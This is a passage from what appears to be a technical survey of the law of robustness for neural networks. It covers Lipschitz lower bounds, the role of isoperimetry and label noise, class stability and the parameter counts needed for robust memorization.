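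Another version gives a lower bound on L itself of about √(d/k) when n is at least d. The function f depends on x only through the k numbers w₁·x, …, w_k·x, so it depends only on the projection of x onto a k-dimensional subspace. Two random inputs with opposite labels are about √2 apart, but their projections are typically only √(2k/d) apart. The output has to change by 2 over that distance, which requires a slope of about √(2d/k). The subspace can depend on the training data, but no subspace keeps the projections of most pairs much further apart than √(2k/d).

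The bound √(d/k) matches the conjecture only when n is close to d. With n = 60,000 and d = 100, the smallest network that can fit the labels has about 600 neurons. For that network, the conjecture gives L of about 10, while √(d/k) is below 1 and therefore uninformative.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj also tested the conjecture on trained networks. They drew 10,000 Gaussian inputs with coin-flip labels, in dimensions from 10 to 5,000, and trained ReLU networks of two sizes, k = n neurons and k = 10n/d neurons. The second size is ten times the minimum and falls from 10,000 neurons at d = 10 to 20 at d = 5,000. The conjectured √(n/k) stays at 1 for the first size and rises from 1 to about 22 for the second. Consistent with the conjecture, the measured slopes were roughly constant for the first size and grew in proportion to √d for the second.

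Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj measured the slope as the largest gradient at 1,000 new random inputs, which can only underestimate L. The small networks are therefore at least as steep as measured, but the large networks might have had narrow spikes that the measurement missed. The conjecture is also about every network that fits the data, and the experiment can't rule out a smooth small network that the optimiser failed to find.

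### One enormous weight

Bubeck and Sellke proved the law for two-layer networks and many other models, but only when the size of the parameters is at most polynomial in n and d. Some limit of this kind is necessary because a single real number can store any amount of information in its digits. For example, one could list all functions with a small L, up to rounding, and give the model one parameter, the position in the list. With p = 1, the law would require L to be at least about √(nd), yet this model can fit the data with a small L.

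Bubeck and Sellke turned this trick into a neural network with three layers. They divide the sphere into 2^d cells according to the signs of the d coordinates. If n is at most 2^d/100, at least three quarters of the random training points are almost certainly alone in their cells. There are 2^(2^d) ways to label the cells +1 or −1, and at least one of them matches the training labels at all these points. The labels are not imposed on a thin strip along each border, so the function can change gradually there, and every labelling extends to a function with L of order d^(3/2). A single weight, which can be as large as 2^(2^d), selects the labelling.

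In 40 dimensions, for example, n can be about 11 billion. With p = 1, the formula √(nd/p) gives about 660,000, but the width of the strips limits L to about 25,000.

The one-parameter network doesn't contradict the formal theorem, because the theorem depends on the logarithm of the parameters' size, which here is about 2^d. The network's single weight has up to 2^d binary digits, at least 100 for each training example, so it stores far more information than the labels contain.

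No practical network works like this. The construction needs a doubly exponential number of neurons with fixed weights, and an activation function that Bubeck and Sellke prove exists but cannot write down. They leave open whether ReLU networks could do the same. A network with 32-bit parameters could not, because each parameter holds too little information.

### Counting functions instead of weights

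Two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations don't need a limit on the weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proves that L ≥ ε√(n/k), up to the square root of a logarithm, whenever such a network fits the data below the noise level by a margin ε.

Earlier proofs laid a grid over the possible weights, which is impossible if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo counts the functions instead. Any ReLU neuron, together with its output weight, can be written as

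α · max(0, u·x − t),

where u has length 1. This is zero on one side of the hyperplane u·x = t and has slope α on the other, so the function has a kink along the hyperplane. If several neurons have their kinks on the same hyperplane, they can be merged into one by adding their coefficients, with any leftover linear part kept separately. Two neurons with coefficients of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000 on the same hyperplane disappear in this step.

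After merging, all the hyperplanes are different. Choose a point that lies on one of them and on none of the others. Near that point every other neuron is linear, so crossing the kink at a right angle changes the slope of f by exactly α. The slope is between −L and L on both sides. Hence

|α| ≤ 2L.

Large coefficients on different kinks therefore always make the function steep somewhere. Take the one-dimensional function

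1,000·max(0, x) − 1,000·max(0, x − 0.001).

The two terms almost cancel, leaving a function that is 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x > 0.001. But its slope between those two points is 1,000.

So a network with a given L has bounded merged coefficients, however large its original weights were. Shmalo also bounds the linear part. A finite net can then cover the possible functions. The logarithm of the net's size is about kd, up to a logarithmic factor, and the union bound works as before. On a sphere, the bound on α has an additional geometric factor, and the argument needs at least three dimensions.

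The proof depends only on the function the network computes, so the number of distinct kinks can replace the number of neurons. If a network has 10,000 neurons but only 100 kinks after merging, the bound for 100 neurons applies. This also covers single-layer convolutional designs, in which many neurons share weights.

It is still unknown whether the logarithm is needed. The argument about kinks also fails for smooth activations such as tanh. Consider

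( tanh(u·x + η) − tanh(u·x) ) / η

for a very small η. The two neurons have coefficients of 1/η and −1/η, which can be as large as we like, but their sum is close to the derivative of tanh, a gentle curve. For general activations, Shmalo proves the conjecture for a single neuron and, in certain ranges of n and d, for slightly larger networks. Three-layer ReLU networks with unlimited weights also remain undecided, because the counterexample uses a special activation.

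### Inputs that are less concentrated

The factor d in the law comes from isoperimetry, which photographs might not satisfy. Besides the ideal cases of Gaussian data and points on a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke allow data made up of several clumps that each satisfy isoperimetry, for instance one per class, as long as there are far fewer clumps than nε². They also allow data on a suitably curved surface inside the input space, in which case the surface's own dimension replaces d.

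An extreme example shows why some such condition is necessary. Suppose each input is picked at random from the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes, with d much larger than n² so that repeats are unlikely. Any two of these vectors are √2 apart, so every way of assigning them +1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, and requiring smoothness rules out none of them. A function chosen in advance matches n labels chosen by fair coin flips with probability 2^(−n), whatever d is. A list of n·2^n random assignments therefore almost certainly contains a match, and its position in the list takes little more than n bits to write down. So a smooth fit needs about n parameters rather than nd.

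*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves the weaker bound of about ε√(n/p) for every distribution on a bounded region, provided the parameters are bounded. The unit-vector example shows that no better bound of this form can hold for all distributions.

This result does not prove the two-layer conjecture for arbitrary data, although Wu, Huang and Zhang present it as a proof. The conjecture is stated in terms of the number of neurons, k, but p in their bound is the number of parameters. A two-layer network with k neurons has about kd parameters, so their bound becomes √(n/(kd)), which is smaller than the conjectured √(n/k) by a factor of √d. Their bound also can't show that p of order n is enough for a smooth fit in practice, as they suggest it may be, because a weaker lower bound only rules out fewer models.

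Many distributions lie between these two extremes. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Examples include Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on convex shapes, and the Laplace distribution, whose density falls off like e^(−|x|). For suitably scaled d-dimensional log-concave data, the probability that an L-Lipschitz function differs from its average by at least t falls roughly like exp(−t√d/L). Under isoperimetry it falls like exp(−t²d/L²), which is much faster when d is large.

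The effect on the law is easy to follow in the coin-flip case. One function now matches all n labels with a probability of about exp(−n√d/L), and the union bound gives p ≥ n√d/L, or

L ≥ n√d/p.

Bubeck and Sellke mention this weaker law for data that satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which bounds a function's variance by a constant times its average squared slope.

In November 2026 Peter recovered the original bound √(nd/p) for such data, but only when the number of parameters times a logarithm, plus a small term for the confidence level, is at most 61n. For larger models, Peter proves a bound of about n√d/p, up to logarithms. Smooth fits fall in this second range, because they would need about nd parameters under the original law, far more than 61n. For a constant L, the extension therefore proves only that p must be at least of order n√d.

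The table compares the three conditions for the earlier example of 60,000 points in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Condition on the inputs | Lower bound on L | Parameters required for constant L | n = 60,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | nd | 6,000,000 |
| Exponential concentration, p above n | n√d/p | n√d | 600,000 |
| Any bounded distribution | √(n/p) | n | 60,000 |

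Peter also shows that the loss in the second row can occur, using a family of functions on Laplace data that fits the labels with L of about n√d/p. But the example needs more than 2^28 times n in place of the 61n, and one dimension for every candidate function, so d grows exponentially with the size of the model. Nobody knows whether the loss also occurs in realistic dimensions. For log-concave data in general, a 2023 theorem of Klartag gives a bound that is also lower by a factor of √(log d). Proofs of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture from October 2026 remove this factor.

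Wu and colleagues prove a different bound, which holds for every family of functions, however many parameters it has. Fitting below the noise level requires L to be at least of order ε·n^(1/d). In a bounded region of d dimensions, n points can't all be much further apart than n^(−1/d), so once there are enough points, some with different labels must be close together.

This bound matters only in low dimensions. For n = 60,000, n^(1/d) is about 3 when d = 10 and about 1.1 when d = 100, and the bound multiplies this by a constant that makes it much smaller. Doubling the bound takes 2^d times as much data. Wu and colleagues call the effect a curse of big data, and suggest using fewer examples or padding the inputs with extra dimensions. Fitting the data only down to the noise level also avoids the bound, without discarding any examples.

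Isoperimetry also depends on how we measure distance. The law uses Euclidean distance, while most attacks on images use ℓ∞. Bubeck and Sellke note that their proof works for any distance for which isoperimetry holds, and they believe that some version of the law is true for ℓ∞. But isoperimetry can easily fail for ℓ∞. Suppose the d pixels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let f be the brightness of the first pixel. Changing every pixel by at most t changes f by at most t, so L = 1 in ℓ∞ distance, yet f takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often. The argument then gives only √(n/p), without the factor d.

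### Other training losses

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and not with squared error. Bubeck and Sellke extend the law to bounded losses that change at a limited rate with the prediction, using a general bound on overfitting. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, give a more direct argument, which also works for models with several outputs. It applies to losses of the form

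D(y, f) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)·(y − f),

where φ is a convex function. These losses are called Bregman divergences. Taking φ(u) = u² gives the squared error (y − f)². Cross-entropy is also of this form, with labels 0 and 1, f as the predicted probability of label 1, and φ as the negative entropy.

What makes these losses convenient is that the best prediction for an input is always its average label g. With y = g + z as before, a few lines of algebra give

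D(y, f) = D(y, g) + D(g, f) − z·(φ′(f) − φ′(g)).

The first term averages to the noise level and the second is never negative, so to get below the noise level, the model must make φ′(f) correlate with the noise z. For squared error, φ′(f) is 2f, and the argument reduces to the earlier proof. Das and colleagues build their proof on a decomposition of this type, which separates the noise from the model's own error.

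For cross-entropy, φ′(f) is log(f/(1 − f)), the raw score that a two-class network computes before converting it into a probability, so the slope that matters is the slope of this score. The noise level is now the entropy of the label given the input. If someone flipped 2% of otherwise clear labels at random, this entropy would be about 0.098, and a model would have to memorise some of the flips to get its average training loss noticeably below that.

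### Depth and other measures of size

The proof uses the number of parameters only to estimate how many different functions an architecture can compute. The estimate gets worse as the network gets deeper. A small change to a weight in the first layer passes through every later layer, and each of them can magnify it. To keep the rounding error small, the grid of parameter values has to become finer by a constant factor for each layer, at least. With D layers, the logarithm of the number of functions is then about Dp, and the bound becomes

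L ≥ √(nd/(Dp)).

With 100 layers, this reduces the required number of parameters by a factor of 100. Taken at face value, it would be a reason to build deep, narrow networks.

Bubeck and Sellke doubt that depth helps this much. The magnification is limited by a product with one factor per layer. Each factor is the most that the layer's weight matrix can stretch its input, or 1 if that is larger. If this product is at most B, then log B replaces D in the formula. For B = 1,000,000, log B is about 14, whether the network has 10 layers or 1,000. To gain more from depth, a network would need a small L despite an exponentially large product, and they know of no such example. With 32-bit parameters, the factor in the formula can't exceed about 22, because log N is at most 22p at any depth.

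One could also drop the parameter count and use the correlation with random signs described earlier, known as a family's Rademacher complexity. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, prove that L is at least a constant divided by a version of this measure. For two-layer networks with output weights of total length at most A and neuron weights of length at most B, they obtain

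L ≥ (c/(AB)) · √(n/k), with c ≈ 0.007.

They describe this as resolving the 2020 conjecture for bounded weights. For deeper networks, their bound falls exponentially with the number of layers, so they conclude that keeping L constant requires about log n layers.

These results constrain smoothness much less than they appear to. The theorem covers functions with a mean squared error below about 0.26, and such a function has a correlation of at least 0.37 with the labels. A family whose Rademacher complexity is well below 0.37 therefore almost certainly cannot fit random labels this well, even with functions that aren't smooth. For a family that can, the theorem guarantees only that L is at least about 0.007/0.37, or 0.02. But any function that outputs +1 at one point on the unit sphere and −1 at another already has L ≥ 1, because the two points are at most 2 apart. Similarly, a network with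 such small weights needs the log n layers to fit random labels at all, whether or not the fit is smooth.

### Labels without noise

Without noise in the labels, the law fails. Suppose the inputs of two classes lie on two parallel planes, one for each class. A score u·x + b, with u perpendicular to the planes, can equal +1 on one plane and −1 on the other. It has d + 1 parameters and fits the labels perfectly, however many examples we add. Its Lipschitz constant L depends only on the gap between the planes, so the number of parameters the law requires, nd/L², grows without limit as n increases.

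The proof fails because there is no noise for the model to fit. It assumes that no function chosen in advance can predict z, which is true of coin flips but not of labels that follow a rule. If the architecture can represent the rule with a smooth function, nothing prevents training from finding that function.

Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If these errors were random flips between two classes, σ² would be about 0.13, and a perfect fit would need about 13% of nd/L² parameters. But only unpredictable errors count toward σ². If annotators consistently mistake a certain style of 1 for a 7, a model can learn their mistake as part of the rule.

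Bubeck and Sellke suggest interpreting σ² more broadly as the difficult part of a learning problem, measured by the error that reasonably good models still make on new data. The law would then apply to datasets without label noise, but the theorem doesn't support this extension, because labels that all current models predict poorly may still follow a rule that some small, smooth function can represent. Bubeck and Sellke expect that a law that doesn't assume noise would have to account for how training works, not just which functions an architecture can represent.

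### When enough parameters are enough

Even when all its conditions hold, the law gives only a lower bound on size. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj also conjectured the converse for two-layer networks: for every k between about n/d and n, and a suitable activation, some network fits the data with L of order √(n/k).

At k = n, the ReLU network described earlier, with one neuron per training point, achieves this. For smaller k, each neuron gets a group of n/k points with the same label. Its weight vector w has to satisfy w·x = 1 at every point in the group, and the shortest such vector has a length of about √(n/k). A single neuron is therefore no steeper than the conjecture allows, but several neurons can be active at the same place, and their slopes add up. The construction therefore guarantees only an L of order (n/k)·log d. With groups of 25 points, this is of order 25·log d, compared with the conjectured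 5.

Near the smallest possible size, two-layer networks with polynomial activations come close to the conjectured value, but only for an approximate fit and for certain values of n. The question is still open for sizes between the two extremes. The bumps on projected inputs described earlier reach √(nd/p), but they aren't two-layer networks.

The existence of a smooth function doesn't guarantee that training will find one. The random features and neural tangent kernel models of Bombari and colleagues, described earlier, show that the outcome can depend on which parameters training adjusts. Shmalo trained two-layer ReLU networks on 192 points in 24 dimensions with coin-flip labels, adding a penalty on an upper bound for L to encourage a smooth fit.

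| Neurons k | Largest slope found | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

With 16 times as many neurons, √(n/k) falls to a quarter of its value, but the measured slope fell by only 14%. Smoother networks of these sizes may still exist, since the penalty is an imperfect substitute for L and Shmalo did not run the optimisation to its true minimum. In the 2020 experiments, which covered a much wider range of sizes, the slope did grow roughly in line with √(n/k).

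## What does robustness cost when only the predicted class must stay fixed?

The law of robustness concerns scores, but a classifier's user sees only the predicted class. Suppose a network outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every training example and has Lipschitz constant L = 10. Dividing the weights of its last layer by 100 shrinks these scores to ±0.01 and L to 0.1. The network is no more robust, because every prediction stays the same and an attacker has to move each input just as far to change it.

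The rescaled network satisfies the law. Its squared error on the training labels is 0.99², or about 0.98. For coin-flip labels this is only 0.02 below the noise level, and the law's lower bound on L shrinks with this margin. But the network still classifies every training point correctly. Von Berg and colleagues raise this objection in *The Price of Robustness* and conclude that the Lipschitz constant of a score need not reflect where the decision boundary lies.

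A law for classifiers therefore has to use the number of wrong predictions instead of squared errors, and a measure of robustness that rescaling doesn't change. One option is the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Another is to fix a radius and require the predicted class to stay the same within that radius of every training example.

### The average distance to the boundary

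The class stability S is the average distance, over the distribution of inputs, from an input x to the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class. Von Berg and colleagues also define the normalized co-stability, which is the average of the certified radius |f(x)|/L. A certified radius never exceeds the true distance to the boundary, so the normalized co-stability is at most S.

In the earlier example on a line, the inputs x = 1 and x = 6 both have a certified radius of 1, but their distances from the boundary are 1 and 4. If they are equally likely, S is 2.5 and the normalized co-stability is 1. Multiplying the score by 100 changes neither value.

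A high S doesn't mean that a classifier is good. The average includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and a classifier that gives every input the same answer has no boundary. A few very stable inputs could also make the average high even if many others are fragile. Isoperimetry limits this second problem because the distance to the boundary has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so it is nearly constant on most of the distribution. If the inputs have a length of about 1, most of their distances to the boundary are within a few multiples of 1/√d of the average.

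### A law for class stability

Von Berg and colleagues first prove their law for finite families of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family. A network with 32-bit parameters belongs to such a family, and as before, p is at most 22 times the network's number of parameters.

Let R be the lowest error rate on new inputs that any classifier in the family achieves. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and p is at least n, then with high probability every classifier whose training error is at least ε below R has

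S ≤ (K/ε) · √(p/(nd)),

where K is an unspecified constant. (The full statement has a second term of order 1/√d, which matters only when p is close to n.) Solving for p gives

p ≥ (ε/K)² · ndS².

This is the original law with S in place of 1/L, so the earlier table for n = 60,000 and d = 100 still applies. Its row for L = 2, for example, gives the size required for a stability of 0.5.

For coin-flip labels that the classifier must match exactly, the earlier proof still works if a signed distance replaces the score. This is the distance to the boundary, counted as positive in class A and negative in class B, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. If its average m is positive, B is the hard label, and by isoperimetry the classifier outputs B with probability at most 2·exp(−dm²/(2c)). The union bound then requires p to be at least of order ndm². If S is much larger than 1/√d, the signed distance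 rarely changes sign, so m is nearly equal to S, which gives the law.

By the same calculation, with d = 100, c = 1 and m = 0.5, a stable classifier that fits noise assigns class B to fewer than 1 in 100,000 new inputs but to half of the training examples. It must therefore surround those examples with small regions of class B that new inputs almost never fall in. Real data would more plausibly form one cluster per class, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to such mixtures. The main boundary could then run between the clusters, and the classifier would need such small regions only around mislabelled examples.

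Making the islands narrower doesn't reduce the number of parameters needed. Narrow islands hardly affect class stability, just as narrow spikes hardly affect a function's average slope. But the family must still contain a classifier with islands in the right places, and isoperimetry makes it very unlikely that any given classifier has them there.

Families with continuous parameters need a further condition, because nearly identical parameters can give very different classifiers. The scores 0.001·tanh(x) and −0.001·tanh(x) have almost the same parameter and values, but put every input except 0 in opposite classes. Both classifiers have a single boundary point, so their class stability can be high. Von Berg and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the scores to stay away from zero on average. They obtain the same law, up to a logarithm, for the normalized co-stability.

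The finite version does not require a Lipschitz constant, so it also covers networks whose outputs jump, such as those with heavily rounded internal values, and transformers, whose attention layers are not Lipschitz in general.

### Stability in trained networks

Von Berg and colleagues measured both quantities in networks of different widths. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons each. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and MNIST networks with step activations, whose neurons switch between two values. With ordinary training, all the networks in the comparison reached at least 99% accuracy on the training images.

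They estimated S by attacking each test image with several methods at radii from 0.01 to 2.0 and recording the smallest change that altered the prediction. On CIFAR-10, both measures of the fully connected networks rose with width and then levelled off. Test accuracy followed the same pattern but reached only about 50%. The class stability of the convolutional and step-activation networks also increased with width.

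The eight-layer MNIST networks at first behaved differently, becoming less stable as their width grew. The narrow ones needed up to seven passes through the training data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed only two. Further training tends to push the boundary away from examples the network already classifies correctly. When von Berg and colleagues trained every network for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. So S depends on a network's training time as well as its size.

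These results agree with the law but hardly test it, because the law only sets an upper limit on stability. For the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks, √(p/(nd)) rises about fivefold between widths 256 and 2,048, but the measured stability could have stayed flat, risen or levelled off without contradicting the law. Only stability above the limit would contradict it, and the limit's exact value is unknown because K is unknown.

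It is also unclear whether these networks meet the law's condition that the training error be below the lowest error any network of the same architecture could achieve on new images. Their 99% training accuracy and 50% test accuracy show severe overfitting, but the same architecture with different weights might classify far more than half of new images correctly.

Von Berg and colleagues suggest that stability levels off as a network approaches the best classifier available to it, because that classifier's own stability is finite. Test accuracy also levelled off, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The measurement may also contribute, because when every attack failed, they recorded a distance of 2.0, the largest radius they tried, which can understate the true distance. This happened mainly with the largest networks, but it affected fewer than 10% of the images, so the effect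 is probably modest. Other distances may be overstated, because a successful attack may not have found the shortest route to the boundary.

In another experiment, they trained networks on a linear classification task with Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions. Stability rose and levelled off when the inputs had low variance, but at higher variances it fell again for the widest networks. They attribute this to weaker concentration of the inputs. But increasing a Gaussian's variance only rescales it, which multiplies S and the law's ceiling by the same factor. The cause is more likely to be how training or the measurement responds to the inputs' scale.

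### Protecting the training examples

Class stability averages over new inputs. Robust memorization instead requires a network to assign each training example's label to every point within distance r of that example, which is the same as having zero robust training error.

Bounds for robust memorization require neither label noise nor isoperimetry. They concern how many parameters an architecture needs to fit every dataset of n points in d dimensions robustly, whatever the points' positions and labels, for a given robustness ratio ρ. The individual values of r and γ don't matter, because multiplying all the inputs by ten multiplies both by ten, and dividing the first layer's weights by ten undoes the change. A lower bound comes from the hardest dataset, so it doesn't show that a dataset of photographs needs as many parameters.

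Without robustness, a network can memorise any n mildly separated points with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021, *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*). For 10,000 examples this is about 100, plus the weights that connect the network to its d inputs. But 10,000 random binary labels contain 10,000 bits, so each parameter has to store about 100 bits. The network also has to be deep, because with D layers it needs about n/D parameters.

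Li and colleagues show that about nd parameters are enough for robust memorization when ρ is below 1/2. Their network has one subnetwork for each example labelled +1. Each subnetwork computes the approximate squared distance from x to its example and converts it into a number that is above 3/4 within the protected radius of that example and below 1/(2n) near any example labelled −1. The final score is four times the sum of these numbers, minus 5/2.

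Near an example labelled +1, the sum is above 3/4 and the score is above 1/2. Near an example labelled −1, the sum is below 1/2, so the score is below −1/2. The squared distance depends on all d coordinates, so each subnetwork needs about d parameters and the whole network needs about nd.

Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, also use about nd parameters, and their construction works for every ρ below 1. Their network is about d neurons wide and has about n layers, up to logarithmic factors. Each layer passes the input to the next, which takes d nonzero weights, but the full weight matrix between two layers of width d has d² entries. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count the zeros too, so they put the size of the same construction at about nd². For n = 10,000 and d = 100, about 1 million of the 100 million weights are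 nonzero.

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Yu and colleagues show that computing a robust memorizer is NP-hard for networks with certain simple structures. For very wide networks, though, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that, under some assumptions, adversarial training brings the loss on attacked training examples close to zero. Their guarantee covers only the attack used during training, and the width it requires can grow exponentially with d.

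### Smaller radii and smaller networks

A network needs fewer parameters if ρ is small. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) shows that plain memorization works at a constant width, but a robustness radius that doesn't shrink as n grows requires a width of about log n. That width is enough as long as ρ is at most about 1/√d. Kim and colleagues calculate that the resulting network has about n parameters.

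The saving comes from first projecting the inputs onto m dimensions. As before, this shrinks the distances between examples to about √(m/d) of their original values, but each protected ball projects to an m-dimensional ball of the same radius. Balls around examples of different classes therefore stay apart only if ρ is below about √(m/d), so m has to be about ρ²d.

Kim and colleagues then apply the network of Yu and colleagues to the projected inputs. With a width of m instead of d, it has about nm² parameters in total, or

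nd²ρ⁴.

Only about nm of them, or ndρ², are nonzero.

For very small ρ, Kim and colleagues use a different method. They project the inputs onto about log n dimensions and divide the space into a grid of cubes. The network works out which cube an input is in, converts the cube's position into a single whole number, and looks up the label for that number using the construction with about √n parameters. This works if every protected ball fits inside one cube. Shifting the grid can achieve that, but each of the n balls rules out some of the possible shifts, so the balls have to become smaller as n grows. The condition is

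ρ ≤ 1/(5n√d).

Within this range, robustness requires no extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. But the range is tiny. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, ρ can be at most 0.000002, and the limit halves whenever the number of examples doubles.

Between this limit and 1/(5√d), Kim and colleagues let some balls cross the walls of the grid and handle the examples in groups. This takes about n·d^(1/4)·√ρ parameters, or about 3,200 in the example at ρ = 0.01. The guarantee is weaker here, because a random point in a protected ball can get the wrong label, with a probability that can be made arbitrarily small but not zero. An attacker could search for these errors, which lie in thin strips near the walls, rather than choose points at random. Using step activations in some neurons removes the errors. For ordinary ReLU networks, the method of Egosi and colleagues gives full protection at this radius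 with about n parameters.

The table gives the number of parameters for n = 10,000 and d = 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The lower bounds count all weights, including zeros.

| Robustness ratio ρ | Necessary | Sufficient, all weights | Sufficient, nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 6 million | 250,000 |
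| 0.9 | 8,400 | 66 million | 810,000 |

Constants matter a good deal in the upper bounds. When ρ is at least 1/3, Kim and colleagues skip the projection and use the network of Yu and colleagues at full width. At ρ = 0.5, the network they construct has on the order of nd² weights, or 100 million. The factor ρ⁴ = 1/16 that reduces this to 6 million is one of the constants that the formula ignores. At smaller ρ, their proof uses the projection only if d is at least 600·log n, which is about 5,500 here.

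### Where the lower bounds come from

Most of the 2,700 parameters at ρ = 0.5 come from a requirement on the first layer. Kim and colleagues consider a dataset with the origin in one class and the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes in the other. As images, these would be a black picture and d pictures with one white pixel each. Each unit vector is at distance 1 from the origin, so γ = 1/2 and r = ρ/2.

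Suppose the first layer has m < d neurons. These neurons receive only m weighted sums of the coordinates, so the input can move in any direction within a subspace of at least d − m dimensions without changing the sums. The squared distances from the d unit vectors to this subspace add up to at most m, so at least one unit vector is within √(m/d) of it.

Let v be the point in the subspace nearest to that unit vector. The first layer can't distinguish v from the origin. If 2r is larger than √(m/d), an attacker can move the unit vector part of the way towards v and move the origin by the same amount in the opposite direction. Both changes are smaller than r, and the two altered inputs now differ by exactly v. The network must give them the same label, although they belong to different classes. To prevent this, 2r, which equals ρ, can be at most √(m/d), and hence

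m ≥ ρ²d.

For ρ = 0.5 and d = 100, the first layer needs at least 25 neurons with 100 weights each. If only nonzero weights count, this lower bound on the number of weights no longer holds, because a neuron may have zero weights on most of its inputs.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit has an even easier task, because one direction that the first layer ignores is enough. If this vector is scaled so that its largest coordinate has absolute value 1, then half of it, with the right sign, is within ℓ∞ distance 1/2 of one of the unit vectors. So for every ρ between 1/2 and 1, the first layer needs d neurons if there are more than d examples. Yu and colleagues had earlier proved this for ρ of at least 0.8. Mądry and colleagues' radius of 0.3 on MNIST gives a ρ of about 0.81, which is in this range, but the bound was proved for the artificial dataset, not for MNIST's digits.

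The remaining lower bound uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Gao and colleagues prove that if an architecture can robustly memorize any n examples at ratios close to 1, its VC dimension is at least of order nd. Plain memorization is possible with an architecture whose VC dimension is about n·log n.

Two training examples are enough to show where the factor d comes from. Any labelling of the d unit vectors as + or − can be written as a vector y = (±1, …, ±1). Suppose y is a training example labelled + and −y is one labelled −. They are 2√d apart, so γ = √d. Every unit vector labelled + is at a distance of √(d − 1) from y, and every one labelled − is at the same distance from −y. A network that predicts the correct class everywhere within this distance of both examples therefore labels all d unit vectors as y specifies.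 The architecture must be able to do this for every y, so it can label the d unit vectors in all 2^d ways. Placing n/2 such pairs far apart extends this to nd/2 points.

This argument works only when the radius is almost the largest possible, since √(d − 1) is 99.5% of γ when d = 100. For smaller ρ, Kim and colleagues use about 1/(1 − ρ²) coordinates for each pair, which gives a VC dimension of order n/(1 − ρ²). This is about 5n at ρ = 0.9 but only 1.3n at ρ = 0.5, where robustness adds very little.

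A network with p parameters has a VC dimension of at most about p², so p must be at least about √(n/(1 − ρ²)). This bound rises to √(nd) as ρ approaches 1. Li and colleagues had already derived √(nd) from the result of Gao and colleagues, but they did not work out how large ρ has to be.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds remains wide and grows with the number of examples. At ρ = 0.5, going from 10,000 to 1 million examples raises the necessary number of parameters from about 2,700 to 3,800, and the sufficient number from 6 million to 625 million.

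### Why √(nd) does not contradict nd

The law of robustness requires a number of parameters proportional to nd, while the VC argument never shows that more than about √(nd) are needed, or 1,000 in the example. These results are compatible because they allow different networks.

The VC dimension can reach about p² only in extremely deep networks. For a network with D layers, Gao and colleagues cite an upper limit of about D·p·log p. At a fixed depth, a VC dimension of nd therefore requires about nd parameters, up to a logarithmic factor, which is the same number the law requires. About √(nd) parameters could be enough only if the network had almost as many layers as parameters.

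The size of the weights also matters. The VC argument allows weights with any number of digits, but the law limits them. Vardi and colleagues prove that their very small memorizing networks need weights with many bits.

Robust memorization is also a weaker requirement than a small Lipschitz constant, because it doesn't restrict the network outside the protected balls. The network's score can be extremely steep there, and a new input may be right next to the boundary. So the law doesn't apply directly to such a network.

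This freedom saves few parameters if the weights have ordinary precision, because the counting argument behind the law still works. Fix a classifier, then draw random points on the unit sphere with coin-flip labels. Let A be the set of points around which the classifier outputs +1 everywhere within distance r, and B the corresponding set for −1. By the earlier midpoint argument, every point of A is at least 2r from every point of B. The distance to A has Lipschitz constant 1, equals 0 on A, and is therefore at least 2r on B.

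By isoperimetry, this function differs from its average by r or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dr²/(2c)). The average is at least r away from either 0 or 2r, so at least one of the two sets has at most this probability. About half of the training examples would have to fall in that set. The classifier therefore protects all n examples with probability at most about exp(−ndr²/(4c)), so the architecture must be able to compute roughly exp(ndr²) different classifiers, ignoring constants in the exponent. With 32-bit weights, that takes on the order of ndr² parameters.

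Random points on the sphere are usually at least 1 apart, so γ is at least about 1/2 and the requirement is of order ndρ². This has the same form as Kim and colleagues' upper bound for nonzero weights. So for networks with ordinary weights, the number of parameters needed to protect a fixed fraction of the gap around every training example grows like nd, as in the law. None of these networks has to classify new inputs correctly. Li and colleagues prove that when a network must also do that, the necessary size can be exponential in d.

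## How large must a network be to be robust on unseen data?

A network that is robust on every training example may still not be robust on new inputs. To have low robust test error, it must assign the correct label to points near inputs it has never seen. If the classes are at least 2γ apart, the function f\* described earlier does this for every ρ below 1. A network could do the same by approximating f\*, and the size of such a network is an upper bound on the number of parameters needed.

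### Copying f\* onto a grid

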